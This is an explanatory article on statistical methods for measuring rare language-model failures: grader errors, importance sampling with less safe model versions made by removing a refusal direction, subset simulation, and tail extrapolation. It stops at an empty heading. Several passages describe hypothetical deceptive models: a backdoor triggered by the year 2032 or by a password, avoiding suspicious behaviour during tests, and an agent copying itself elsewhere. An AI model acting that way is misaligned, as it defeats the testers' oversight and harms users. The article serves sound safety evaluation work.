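Computing is now cheap enough that very large tests are often possible. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, point out that other doubts then matter more, including whether the tester can trust whatever judges the results (the grader, for a language model).

Suppose a model's true failure rate is one in 100,000, and the grader wrongly flags 0.1 percent of safe responses. A million responses would then contain about 10 real failures and 1,000 false alarms. A larger sample would raise both numbers in proportion. A perfectly safe model would look almost the same, with about 1,000 flags instead of 1,010.

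In principle, the tester can subtract the false alarms. If the grader catches a share s of real failures and wrongly flags a share f of safe responses, the total share it flags is

q = s·p + f(1 − p)

and so p = (q − f)/(s − f). But p is now a small difference between two much larger numbers. To get p to within 10 percent in this example, the tester has to know f to within about one in a million. That takes roughly a billion graded responses that the tester already knows are safe, whereas with a perfect grader, ten million responses would be enough to measure p itself.

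False alarms could also inflate results like those of Angell and colleagues, who list the grader's errors among their limitations. If a grader wrongly flagged one safe response in 10,000, a perfectly safe model would still appear to give at least one harmful response to 63 percent of requests over 10,000 samples of each request. But only 17.9 percent of requests produced any flagged response from Olmo-3-7B, so if false alarms were spread evenly over the requests, their rate was at most about one in 50,000. False alarms therefore can't explain most of the 74 percent for Llama-3.1-8B, unless the grader misjudges that model's safe responses much more often.

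A second stage of review removes most false alarms with moderate effort. In the example with a million responses, a person would read the 1,010 flagged ones. If that reviewer wrongly confirms 1 percent of the false alarms, about 10 false alarms remain alongside the 10 real failures, and another independent reviewer would remove nearly all of the remaining false alarms. This works only if the reviews are independent, and a response that confuses one grader may well confuse the next.

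Missed failures are harder to correct because reviewing the flagged responses never uncovers them. If the grader catches 70 percent of real failures, about three of the 10 are among the nearly 999,000 unflagged responses. A reviewer who reads 10,000 of those at random has about a 3 percent chance of finding at least one. By the rule of three, reviewers would have to read about 300,000 unflagged responses carefully, without finding a failure, to show that fewer than one in 100,000 are missed failures.

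The tester could instead estimate s by giving the grader responses already known to be harmful. If s is 0.5, the upper limit after a clean run rises from 3/n to 6/n, so the test needs twice as many samples to reach the same limit. But known failures may be easier to recognise than the ones nobody has noticed, and Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could produce harmful behaviour that evades detection. If the grader never recognises a certain kind of failure, s is zero for that kind and no number of samples gives a limit. If the grader only underrates the failures, the tester can lower the threshold for flagging a response. If the grader then flags 1 percent of responses instead of 0.1 percent, the reviewer has about 10,000 to read instead of 1,000.

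## How does importance sampling measure a rare failure with fewer samples?

Importance sampling makes failures common during the test, then corrects the estimated failure rate to account for this. On language models, the reduction in samples needed compared with plain sampling ranges from none to a factor of 156, and most reductions are below a factor of 20. The correction is reliable only if the altered test produces every important kind of failure, and testers often can't tell from the results whether it did.

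### The estimator

Let P(x) be the probability of x under plain sampling, where x can be an input or a response. The tester draws instead from a proposal distribution, Q, chosen to make failures common. Each failure then counts as its weight rather than as 1:

w(x) = P(x) / Q(x)

A harmful response with a probability of one in a million under P and one in 100 under Q counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure. The estimated failure probability is the average over all n samples, with safe ones counting as zero:

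estimate = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ)h(xᵢ)

Here h is 1 for a failure and 0 for a safe result. The estimate is right on average. The proposal produces a failure x with probability Q(x), and x then contributes P(x)/Q(x), so its average contribution is P(x). Adding these contributions over all the failures gives the true failure probability, p. This holds only if Q gives some probability to every failure that P can produce.

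Two numbers determine the precision. One is q, the failure rate under the proposal. The other is c, the standard deviation of the weights among failures divided by their mean. The failures' weights must average p/q, since a share q of the samples has to contribute a total of p. Their mean square is then (p/q)²(1 + c²), and multiplying by q gives the mean square contribution of one sample, p²(1 + c²)/q. Subtracting p² gives the variance, and dividing by p² gives

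relative variance per sample = (1 + c²)/q − 1

Dividing this by n and taking the square root gives the relative error. Under plain sampling, q equals p and every weight is 1, so the formula becomes 1/p − 1. For a failure probability of 0.0001, the number of samples needed for a relative error of 10 percent is:

| Method | q | c² | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 0.0001 | 0 | about 1 million |
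| Importance sampling, equal weights | 0.5 | 0 | 100 |
| Importance sampling, uneven weights | 0.5 | 99 | 19,900 |
| Importance sampling, very uneven weights | 0.5 | 4,999 | about 1 million |

A c² of 99 arises, for example, when one failure in 100 carries all the weight. The 19,900 samples then include about 9,950 failures, but only about 100 of them carry any weight. Statisticians call this smaller number the effective sample size, which equals the number of failures divided by 1 + c².

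The ideal proposal produces only failures, in the same proportions as the original model does. Every weight then equals p, the total probability of failure, so a single sample gives the exact answer. Testers would need to know p and which outputs are failures to build this proposal, so they look for an approximation. Owen (2018) warns in the lecture slides *Monte Carlo* that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy but can also give infinite variance.

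Engineers used the method on self-driving cars before anyone applied it to language models. In a simulator, they can make other drivers behave dangerously far more often than on real roads, then weight each crash by the probability of that behaviour on real roads divided by its probability in the simulator. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) evaluated a driving system 2 to 20 times faster than with plain sampling. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) trained the surrounding traffic to create dangerous situations and reported speed-ups of 1,000 to 100,000 times. Both results depend on knowing how often real drivers behave in each way, because that probability, P, appears in every weight.

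### Finding the inputs that cause failures

In 2024, Wu and Hilton brought the problem to language models, using very small ones with one to four layers. They estimated the probability of a very simple "failure," in which a random input makes a particular token, or piece of text, the model's most likely next one. These probabilities ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. To get reference values, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs from each of eight distributions. Even then, a token with a probability of one in a billion would be the top prediction only about four times per distribution.

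The importance sampling methods search for inputs that give the target token a high score. One draws inputs from a distribution in which an input's probability grows exponentially with that score. Importance sampling outperformed extrapolation from the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes on the way to an output.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, retested the same methods and found that importance sampling often gave an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest tokens, because the search had found no input that produced the token. Wu and Hilton's score is infinite for an estimate of zero, so they first adjusted every method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which a tester would not have in practice. With a score that accepts zeros and penalises overestimates and underestimates about equally,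 Parulekar and Liu's own method, a form of staged simulation, did better than importance sampling. The main extrapolation method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate.

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* also varies the input, but with larger models and more ordinary questions. It uses nine school maths templates, each with about 100,000 versions. The researchers asked each question several times and counted a failure when the majority answer was wrong, so the failures are mathematical errors rather than harmful behaviour.

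To find a proposal, they used the cross-entropy method, which works in rounds. It starts with every value of every name and number equally likely, and repeats four steps:

1. Draw questions from the current proposal and record which ones the model fails.
2. Weight each failure by P/Q, so that the values the proposal already favours don't count for too much.
3. Calculate how often each value occurs among the weighted failures.
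4. Move the proposal a tenth of the way towards those frequencies.

In the template about blue golf balls, 2/7 is one of 31 possible fractions, so it appears in about 3 percent of questions. But it accounted for about 82 percent of failures by gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. If the tester adjusted only this fraction, 2/7 would appear in about 11 percent of the proposal's questions after one round and 55 percent after ten, when failures would be 14 times as common as under plain sampling.

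The number of samples needed would fall by a factor of only about 2.3. The other 18 percent of failures would come up less than half as often as before, and each would count about 36 times as much as a failure on 2/7. In the formula, q rises by a factor of 14, but c² rises from 0 to about 5, which cancels most of the gain. In the researchers' measurements for this model and template, adjusting all the names and numbers reduced the samples needed by a factor of between 2.4 and 5.4.

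The 156-fold reduction in samples came from a template about harvesting fruit, where Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong. Only one question in 540 contains that pair of numbers. The reduction was about 3-fold with a majority vote over 8 answers. A vote over 16 answers removed most of the random mistakes, so nearly all the remaining failures involved 35 × 43, and the reduction rose to 156-fold. Most of the other reductions were below 10-fold, and there was sometimes none where failures were common and spread out.

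The researchers could check their estimates because they had already run the models on every version of each template. They reported only settings at which a 99 percent confidence interval contained the true rate in 98 to 100 percent of repeated trials, and they calculated the savings from the best combinations of sample sizes. A tester who doesn't know the true rate can't select settings that way and might save less.

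The estimates were precise enough to distinguish models that ordinary accuracy scores would not. On one template, gpt-oss-20b failed on 0.0254 percent of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on 0.0328 percent, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 0.0614 percent. All three were more than 99.9 percent accurate, yet the Qwen model failed 2.4 times as often as gpt-oss-20b.

This version of the cross-entropy method needs some failures to start with, because its first round is plain sampling and the proposal doesn't change after a round with no failures. The researchers excluded nine of the 27 pairs of model and template because they had seen no failures in 100,000 questions, though a tester would most want help in those cases.

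### Using a less safe version of the model

Angell and colleagues avoided this starting problem by taking their proposal from a less safe version of the model. They kept the request fixed and varied the response. To make the less safe version, they recorded the model's activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, then subtracted the harmless average from the harmful average. The difference is a direction linked to refusing. Partly removing this direction while the model writes makes refusals less likely, without retraining.

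The more of this direction they removed, the more often the model responded harmfully, which raises q. But its responses also became less like the original model's, which makes the weights more uneven and raises c. They used two further adjustments to keep the proposal close to the original:

- **Mixing:** the probability of each next token is a weighted average of the two models' probabilities.
- **Switching:** the less safe version writes only the first part of the response, and the original model writes the rest. After the switch, P and Q agree on every token, so the weight stops changing.

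They then had to choose the strength of the removal, the proportions of the mixture and the switching point. They sampled responses using many random combinations of the three settings and applied the cross-entropy method to the harmful ones. The best combination is the one with the highest value of

Σ w(xᵢ)h(xᵢ) log Q(xᵢ)

The logarithm heavily penalises a proposal that gives almost no probability to a failure with a large weight. The tester can calculate this sum for a new combination without generating new responses, by working out how probable the existing ones would have been under that combination. The researchers compared combinations on a tenth of the requests and used the best-scoring one for all of them.

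With 1,000 samples per request, their estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 plain samples. Overall, they report that importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples and could estimate a probability of around one in 10,000 with 500. They also estimated how often two models flattered the user or invented facts in reply to harmless questions. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was greater for rarer behaviour.

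These comparisons cover only requests for which the 10,000 plain samples included a harmful response. The method also produced much smaller estimates, which nobody has checked. For a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, it estimated the model Phi-4's failure probability at five in a trillion. Plain sampling would need about 200 billion responses to produce one such failure. For Qwen2.5-7B, the estimate was zero for the same request but 14 percent for a paraphrase. The estimate was zero because none of the sampled responses counted as harmful, so the model might still produce one.

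Angell and colleagues checked some of the large increases that paraphrasing caused. They took 100 requests and drew 100 plain samples for each, using both the original wording and the paraphrase with the highest estimated risk. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful response to 11 percent of the originals and 61 percent of the paraphrases.

Importance sampling did less well in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a rival method. With 1,024 samples on Llama-3.1-8B, its average estimate was 31 percent too low for disinformation, 44 percent too low for harassment and 129 percent too high for illegal goods. However, the proposal tested barely made failures more common, if at all. For disinformation, 2.3 percent of its responses were harmful, compared with 2.6 percent of the original model's. When q is no higher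 than p, importance sampling can't save any samples. For illegal goods, each run had about four harmful responses, with an average effective sample size of one. These results show that the method depends heavily on the proposal, but they are little evidence of how it performs with a good one.

In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri blended the next-token scores of Qwen 3 4B with those of a less safe version in varying proportions, then measured how often each blend complied with a harmful request. The logarithm of the compliance rate fell roughly in a straight line as the blend approached the original model, so they extended the line to estimate the original's rate.

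They judged each method by how well its estimates separated requests that the model answered at least once in 100,000 tries from requests that it never answered. Their method matched plain sampling with up to 30 times fewer responses, and it beat importance sampling. But their version of importance sampling used the less safe model without mixing, switching or tuning. Their method also assumes that the line stays straight where they can't observe it, and they acknowledge that this may not hold elsewhere.

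### Failures that the proposal misses

The most serious danger is that the proposal almost never produces some important kind of failure. Suppose a model gives a harmful response with probability 1 in 10,000. With probability 1 in 100,000 it complies immediately, and with probability 9 in 100,000 it refuses at first and then gives the instructions anyway. The tester uses a proposal that produces immediate compliance half the time but produces the second kind of failure only once in a million responses.

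A run of 1,000 samples will contain about 500 immediate compliances. If each has an equal weight of 0.00002, the estimate is one in 100,000 with a standard error of about 3 percent. The true failure probability is ten times higher, but nothing in the results shows this, since the effective sample size is 500 and the other kind of failure has a 99.9 percent chance of never appearing.

If it does appear once, that single response has a weight of 90 and raises the estimate to 9 percent, which is 900 times too high. As in active testing, the estimator is still right on average, but a single run will almost certainly give an underestimate.

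Liu and colleagues measured an error of this kind using a small model that writes children's stories and a grader that scores each story's toxicity. They built the proposal to find stories that scored at least 5, then reused the same samples to estimate how often the score reached lower thresholds. The table compares Angell and colleagues' method with about a million plain samples.

| Minimum score for a failure | Failures per 100,000, plain sampling | Failures per 100,000, reused samples | Error |
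|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.4 | 4.5 | +3% |
| 4.5 | 6.6 | 5.3 | −20% |
| 4 | 12.2 | 7.8 | −36% |
| 3 | 28.9 | 12.1 | −58% |

Lowering the threshold added milder stories that the proposal distribution wasn't designed to favour. A tester who knew that the definition of failure had changed could build a new proposal, but not for a kind of failure that nobody has thought of.

In another of their experiments, the apparent precision was also misleading. About 45 percent of the stories sampled from the proposal were failures, and the average effective sample size was 747, which suggests an error of about 4 percent. But across 40 runs, the reported spread of the estimates was more than twice their mean, and about 11 percent of the runs gave an estimate of zero.

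Some failures may be beyond the reach of any practical proposal. Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* (2025) gives the example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. A proposal that never samples inputs that indicate this year will never produce the failure. Wu and Hilton describe an even harder case, in which the trigger depends on a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code calculated from the input, which makes searching for it hopeless. Hilton argues that methods that examine a model's internals are more promising for such problems than methods that only observe its behaviour.

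### Safeguards

The standard protection, as in active testing, is to draw some of the samples from the original distribution. Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, showed that this limits the weights. If a share λ of the samples comes from P, the weight becomes

P / (λP + (1 − λ)Q)

which can never exceed 1/λ. With λ = 0.1, no weight is above 10, and importance sampling needs at most about ten times as many samples as plain sampling, however bad the rest of the proposal is. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* used values of λ from 0.1 to 0.5, with broadly similar savings.

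A defensive mixture limits the damage from a missed failure but does little to help the tester find it. In the example above, with λ = 0.1, the tester would need about 300,000 samples for a 95 percent chance of seeing the second kind of failure, compared with about 33,000 under plain sampling. The limit on the weight holds only if the tester chooses between P and Q once for the whole response. Angell and colleagues mix the two models at every token, so the limits for each token multiply. If each model contributes half of the probability, the weight can reach 2 after one token and 1,024 after ten.

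Repeating the test with several proposals can reveal a failure that one of them misses, but not one that they all miss. A tester can also average the weights of all the samples, including the safe ones. This average should be close to 1, and a much lower value suggests that the proposal misses a large part of what the model normally does. But missing failures with a total probability of 9 in 100,000 would lower the average by only 0.00009, which is too little to notice.

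Grader errors can matter more than under plain sampling. In the worked example with p = 0.0001 and q = 0.5, the average weight is 0.0002 for a real failure and 2 for a safe response. Wrongly flagging one typical safe response therefore counts as much as 10,000 real failures. In a run of 100 samples, it would raise the estimate from 0.0001 to about 0.02. The tester can reduce this risk by reading the flagged responses with the largest weights, which are usually few.

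### Long responses and closed models

The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its weight is a product too. Even a slight mismatch between the two models at each token builds up. Suppose the ratio P/Q at each token typically varies by about 10 percent, independently of the others. If the logarithms of the ratios follow a bell curve, then after T tokens

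c² = exp(0.01T) − 1

For a response of 100 tokens, c² is about 1.7. In the example with p = 0.0001 and q = 0.5, reaching a relative error of 10 percent would take about 440 samples. For 1,000 tokens, c² is about 22,000, and the same precision would take 4.4 million samples, more than four times as many as plain sampling needs.

Switching back to the original model early on avoids most of this growth, because only the tokens before the switch affect the weight. Switching early works best when the opening of a response largely determines whether the rest is harmful. It may help much less with a model that writes thousands of tokens of reasoning before answering, or with an agent that goes wrong on its fiftieth action. Angell and colleagues tested only single replies from models that don't reason at length. They describe how to extend the formula to reasoning and to conversations, where the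 tester would also need a simulated user, but they haven't tried either.

The method also requires access to the model's internals. The tester needs the activations to build the less safe version and the original model's probability for every token the proposal generates. The developer has all of this, but an outside tester who can only send prompts and read replies does not.

When only the input varies, the weights depend on how likely each input is, so the tester doesn't need the model's probabilities. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* could therefore include Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose internals Google has not released. The paper's questions came from templates written for the study, so the exact probability of each question was known. A tester can't know the exact probability of a prompt from the public.

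## How can a rare failure be reached in stages?

A tester can reach a rare failure through a series of milder ones by repeatedly keeping the most severe tenth of the samples and generating new ones at least as severe. Estimating a probability of one in 10,000 then takes a few thousand responses instead of hundreds of thousands. Unlike importance sampling, the method needs no reweighting. But it needs a score that rises as a response gets closer to failing, and some catastrophic failures may not have one.

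### Subset simulation

The method relies on breaking one small probability into several larger ones. Zuev (2015), in *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation*, gives the example of a coin that lands heads on every toss. Ten heads in a row have a probability of 1 in 1,024, but each further head has a probability of one half. In general, if F₁, F₂ and so on are increasingly severe events, each contained in the one before, then

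P(F) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ given F₁) × … × P(F given Fₘ₋₁)

where F is the failure and Fₘ₋₁ is the last event before it.

Siu-Kui Au and James Beck introduced subset simulation in *Estimation of Small Failure Probabilities in High Dimensions by Subset Simulation* (2001). One of their examples was a five-storey building in an earthquake. Related methods are called splitting and multilevel splitting. The OpenTURNS software documentation page *Subset sampling method* traces them to neutron physics in 1951.

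For a building, the score might be how far the roof moves, with failure defined as movement beyond a limit. The tester then follows four steps:

1. Draw 1,000 samples from the reference distribution and score each one.
2. Keep the 100 with the highest scores, and set a threshold just below the lowest of them.
3. Make small random changes to these 100 to produce 900 new samples, all above the threshold.
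4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until at least a tenth of the samples are failures.

The changes in step 3 must account for how often each input occurs, or the samples will drift towards earthquakes that almost never happen. If an input follows a standard bell curve, the tester accepts a change from x to x′ with probability exp((x² − x′²)/2), or always if that exceeds 1. The tester therefore accepts a move from 1 to 2 about 22 percent of the time and always accepts a move from 2 to 1. If the changed sample scores below the threshold, the tester discards it and counts the old sample again. This technique is called Markov chain Monte Carlo.

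### A failure probability of one in 10,000

Suppose the failure probability is 0.0001 and the tester uses 1,000 samples per level. Each level after the first reuses 100 samples, so it needs only 900 new ones.

| Level | New samples | Share above the next threshold | Probability reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 900 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 900 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 900 | 0.1 (failures) | 0.0001 |

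The total is 3,700 samples. If they were independent, the relative variance at each level would be (1 − 0.1)/(1,000 × 0.1), or 0.009. The relative variances of the four levels add up to about 0.036, whose square root gives a relative error of 19 percent. With plain sampling, 3,700 responses would contain 0.37 failures on average, and 69 percent of such tests would contain none. Plain sampling would need about 280,000 responses to match the 19 percent error.

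The advantage grows as failures become rarer, because each tenfold drop in probability requires only 900 more samples. Zuev tried the method on a problem with a known probability of one in ten billion. A run with 9,100 samples gave an estimate of 1.58 in ten billion.

The real error is larger than calculated above, because each new sample starts as an altered copy of an old one. If every three samples at levels 2 to 4 provide only as much information as one independent sample, the error in the worked case rises from 19 to 30 percent. If every change failed, level 2 would consist of ten copies each of 100 samples, and level 4 would consist of 1,000 copies of a single sample. Zuev explains that small changes produce near-copies, while large changes mostly fail and leave exact copies. He recommends making changes of a size that keeps 30 to 50 percent of the altered samples above the threshold.

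Keeping a smaller share of samples at each level reduces the number of levels but makes each level's threshold harder to set accurately. *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (2026) gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for this share.

### RareTrap

Making a small change to a prompt is harder than making a small change to an earthquake, because text has no obvious scale and nobody knows the probability of each prompt. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, get round both problems with a method called RareTrap. It builds its own prompt distribution from a second language model, the surrogate, which is usually small. Every language model represents each token in its vocabulary as a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. RareTrap uses the surrogate's points as follows:

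1. Draw 200 random numbers from a standard bell curve.
2. Use a fixed formula to turn them into 40 points, spread out in a similar way to the surrogate's tokens.
3. Replace each point with the nearest token, which gives a prompt of 40 tokens.
4. Send the prompt to the model under test and score the response.

Subset simulation then makes small changes to the 200 numbers, which changes some of the tokens. The tester needs only the prompts and responses, so the method also works on closed models.

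The prompts are mostly strings of characters from several scripts, with no clear request. Eshra and colleagues measured two behaviours that waste computing power: runaway length, meaning a response of at least 20,000 tokens, and repetition. They score repetition as 1 minus the product of the shares of two-, three- and four-token sequences that are distinct, and they count a score of 0.99 or more as a failure. In one runaway response, a DeepSeek model wrote "I think I need to stop here" and continued for about 18,000 more tokens.

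They tested ten open models in 40 combinations of model, surrogate and behaviour. In 16 of these, at least a tenth of the first 200 prompts caused a failure, so they reported that share directly. The other 24 took between 1,900 and 3,700 responses each. For four combinations, they compared the average of five RareTrap runs with plain sampling, and all four averages fell within plain sampling's 95 percent confidence interval. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities this check covered.

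Another of their experiments suggests that the estimate from a single run can be far from the true probability. For the model Qwen3-14B, they estimated the probability of a response of at least 20,000 tokens at 0.39 percent, and of at least 32,768 tokens at 0.76 percent. The true probability can't be higher for the longer limit, because every response that reaches it also reaches the shorter one. With independent samples, each estimate would have an error of about 14 percent. Unless they drew a new random formula for the second test, at least one estimate must be off by much more than that.

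They also tested two commercial models from early 2026, for runaway length only:

| Model | Reasoning effort | Length counted as a failure | Responses used | Estimated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | medium | 6,000 tokens | 3,700 | 1 in 4,300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | high | 20,000 tokens | 3,700 | 1 in 3,000 |
| GPT-5.4 | extra high | 20,000 tokens | 1,900 | 1 in 76 |

At the 20,000-token limit, the estimate for GPT-5.4 is about 39 times the one for Claude, but the two aren't directly comparable. GPT-5.4 had a higher reasoning setting, and in nearly all of its runaway responses, hidden reasoning used up the whole token allowance before any answer appeared. A safety filter also blocked 73 percent of the initial prompts to Claude.

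### One model, several probabilities

The estimates depend heavily on the surrogate. The table compares results from Qwen3-0.6B with results from another surrogate, which in three cases was the tested model itself.

| Model tested | Behaviour | Other surrogate | Probability with other surrogate | Probability with Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Nano 9B | Length | itself | 54.5% | 0.93% |
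| Mistral 7B | Length | itself | 1.9% | 9.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | Length | itself | 0.33% | 0.39% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Length | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 8.6% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Repetition | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.088% | 5.0% |

Eshra and colleagues describe the effect as up to two orders of magnitude, and the largest change in their results is about 59-fold. Neither surrogate consistently gives the higher estimate. With Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate, lengthening the prompts from 20 to 80 tokens also reduced Qwen3-14B's estimated probability of runaway length from 1.0% to 0.086%.

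Each estimate therefore depends on both the model and the prompt distribution. Eshra and colleagues say their figures are not estimates of how common these behaviours are in real use. Using the same surrogate for every model allows a controlled comparison, but the size of the gap between models can still depend on the choice of surrogate. The repetition rates of Nemotron 3.5 Lightning and Qwen3.8-27B were close when the surrogate was Qwen3-0.6B, at 5.7 and 5.0 percent, but with Qwen2.5-0.5B the Nemotron model's rate was seven times that of Qwen3.8-27B.

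### Failures without milder precursors

Subset simulation doesn't work when the failure is all-or-nothing. Suppose a model obeys an attacker only when the prompt contains a secret password, and every other response scores 0. All of the first 1,000 samples will almost certainly score 0, so the choice of the "worst" 100 is arbitrary, and changing them slightly produces more zeros. The threshold never rises, and the tester is in effect doing plain sampling with less varied prompts.

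The probability estimate can also be wrong. Every sample scores at least 0, so the probability of passing a threshold of 0 is 1, but a program that assumes a tenth of the samples pass each threshold would still divide its estimate by ten at every level. In a similar case, the first two thresholds were both 275 tokens in one RareTrap run on Qwen3-14B, which used 100 random numbers instead of 200. Eshra and colleagues gave no probability for that run, and they list tied scores as a limitation.

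RareTrap worked on runaway length even though the last step was often large. For Nemotron Nano, the thresholds went from 637 to 1,267 tokens and then to 20,000. A response that fails to stop tends to run to the tester's limit, so few responses had lengths in between. But runaway responses were common enough among the moderately long ones for the method to find them. A password, by contrast, would be no more common among the samples kept at each level than among those discarded.

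A score can also rise steadily and still lead to the wrong answer. Suppose two in every 10,000 prompts cause a failure. One has neighbours that cause milder failures, while the other is isolated, so any small change to it gives a harmless response. About 90 percent of runs will have no isolated failure in the first 1,000 samples. Later levels are unlikely to reach one, because the harmless responses around it fall below the threshold. Most runs will therefore give similar estimates of about one in 10,000, half the true failure probability. OpenTURNS warns that researchers have found cases in which subset simulation does not converge to the true probability.

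Liu and colleagues measured how much the choice of score matters, using a related method that works on partly written responses. They pause a batch of responses at intervals and group them by apparent progress towards a failure. They then copy responses in the sparse groups and drop some from the crowded ones, adjusting each response's weight to compensate. The estimate is right on average however they group the responses, but its precision depends on the grouping. The table shows results for toxic children's stories, which have a probability of about 1 in 80,000.

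| How they grouped the unfinished stories | Efficiency compared with plain sampling | Runs that estimated zero |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.18 times | 91% |
| By toxicity so far | 0.38 times | 6% |
| By the model's activations at first, then by toxicity | 2.16 times | 3% |

Grouping by toxicity alone took Liu and colleagues more than twice as many samples as plain sampling, even though toxicity was what they wanted to measure. They explain that the beginning of a text often gives little sign of how it will end. The ideal score would be the probability that an unfinished response ends in failure. But before the first token, that score is the probability the tester is trying to estimate, as Yang, Mittal and colleagues point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026).

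### Do catastrophic failures have usable scores?

Some physical failures come with a natural score, such as the distance between two aircraft. Two that pass 600 feet apart are closer to a collision than two that pass 5,000 feet apart, and a small change in course changes the distance a little. For harmful text, some graders give scores on a scale, which testers can use instead. But a well-trained model refuses most harmful requests, and if the grader gives every refusal a 0, testers can't tell from the scores which refusals came closest to being harmful answers.

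A model's internal scores can show how close it came to failing. For their staged method, Parulekar and Liu replaced a yes-or-no outcome, whether a chosen token is the model's top prediction, with the gap between the model's internal score for that token and its score for the strongest rival. A near miss then ranked above a distant one. A tester could similarly measure how close a model came to starting its reply with "Sure" instead of a refusal. Both measurements require access to the model's internals. Parulekar and Liu also changed the activations directly rather than the text, so their estimates depended on a fitted distribution of activations. They traced some large underestimates to a poor fit.

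A severity score is useful only if milder failures lead towards the catastrophic one. An insult, for example, is more harmful than a polite refusal but no closer to a recipe for a nerve agent. A tester could instead count the necessary steps of the recipe that a response gets right, although that would take an expert grader. For an AI agent that might copy itself to another computer, the score could rise as it looks for passwords, uses one, and then transfers files.

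Such scores suit failures that build up gradually. They would help little with a model like the one in Hilton's example, which behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. If that model also avoided suspicious behaviour during tests, it might score lower than a harmless but clumsy one, and the tester would discard its samples at the first level.

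## Can unseen failures be forecast from more common ones?

A tester who has seen no failures can still measure how close a model came to failing, then extrapolate to rarer cases. When researchers at Anthropic tried this on Claude models, 72 percent of their forecasts for the riskiest prompt fell within a factor of ten of the true value. But these forecasts can be thousands of times too low if the rare failures have a different cause from the near misses.

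### Extending a tail

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample, such as the highest flood in a century. Its central result, the Fisher-Tippett-Gnedenko theorem, concerns the maximum of many independent draws from one distribution. If the distribution of the rescaled maximum converges as the number of draws grows, it takes one of three forms. Heavy-tailed distributions, whose largest values can dwarf the rest, lead to the Fréchet form. Many distributions with an upper limit lead to the Weibull form, and many in between, including the bell curve, lead to the Gumbel form. The theorem doesn't give the number of draws needed for the maximum to follow its limiting form closely.

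The Gumbel form is convenient because its tail is easy to extrapolate. A Gumbel variable is below x with probability exp(−e^(−(x−μ)/β)), where μ sets its position and β its spread. When x is large, the inner exponential is tiny, so the probability of exceeding x is approximately e^(−(x−μ)/β). The logarithm of that probability falls in a straight line as x increases, so a tester can fit a line to the highest values in a small sample and extend it.

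Jones and colleagues apply this to prompts. They convert each prompt's failure probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p)

which rises with p and has no upper limit. Every score converts back to a probability between 0 and 1, so extending the line never gives an impossible answer. If S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ, the line is

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set. The score that one prompt in n exceeds is then −(log n + b)/a.

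They expect the Gumbel form by analogy with training. A language model's prediction error falls along a regular curve as its training grows, and drawing more prompts and keeping the riskiest is also a kind of optimisation. The analogy makes the straight line plausible, but only tests can show whether it holds.

Here is an invented example with a test set of 1,000 prompts:

| One prompt in | Has a failure probability of at least | Score ψ | Source |
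|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10 billion | −3.14 | test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 million | −2.91 | test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 2.5 million | −2.69 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 130,000 | −2.47 | forecast |
| 1 million | 1 in 12,500 | −2.24 | forecast |

Each tenfold increase in prompts raises the score by the same amount. It also shrinks the exponent in the odds by a fifth, so that one in 10^10 becomes one in 10^8, then one in 10^6.4.

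Counting failures is impractical at these rates, so Jones and colleagues mostly calculated the probability that the model would reply with one fixed sentence, which doesn't require sampling any replies. Importance sampling could estimate the total probability of all harmful replies.

### Three measures of risk

Suppose a deployment consists of 1,000 prompts. One has a 20 percent chance of producing a failure, and the other 999 each have a 0.1 percent chance.

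The worst-query risk is the highest of these probabilities, 20 percent. The behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose failure probability exceeds a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 10 percent, it is one in 1,000. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers every prompt once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Here the chance that the deployment produces a failure is 71 percent. Without the riskiest prompt it would still be 63 percent, so a deployment can be almost certain to produce a failure even if no single prompt is dangerous.

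The tester can use the fitted line to forecast each measure. For the worst-query risk over n prompts, the forecast is the failure probability that one prompt in n is expected to exceed. The behaviour frequency is forecast as 1/n, where n is the number of prompts at which the line reaches the threshold. In the invented example, the line reaches 10 percent at about one prompt in two trillion. For the aggregate risk, the tester simulates a deployment, drawing failure probabilities from the test results and using the line for those too rare to appear there.

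### How accurate were the forecasts?

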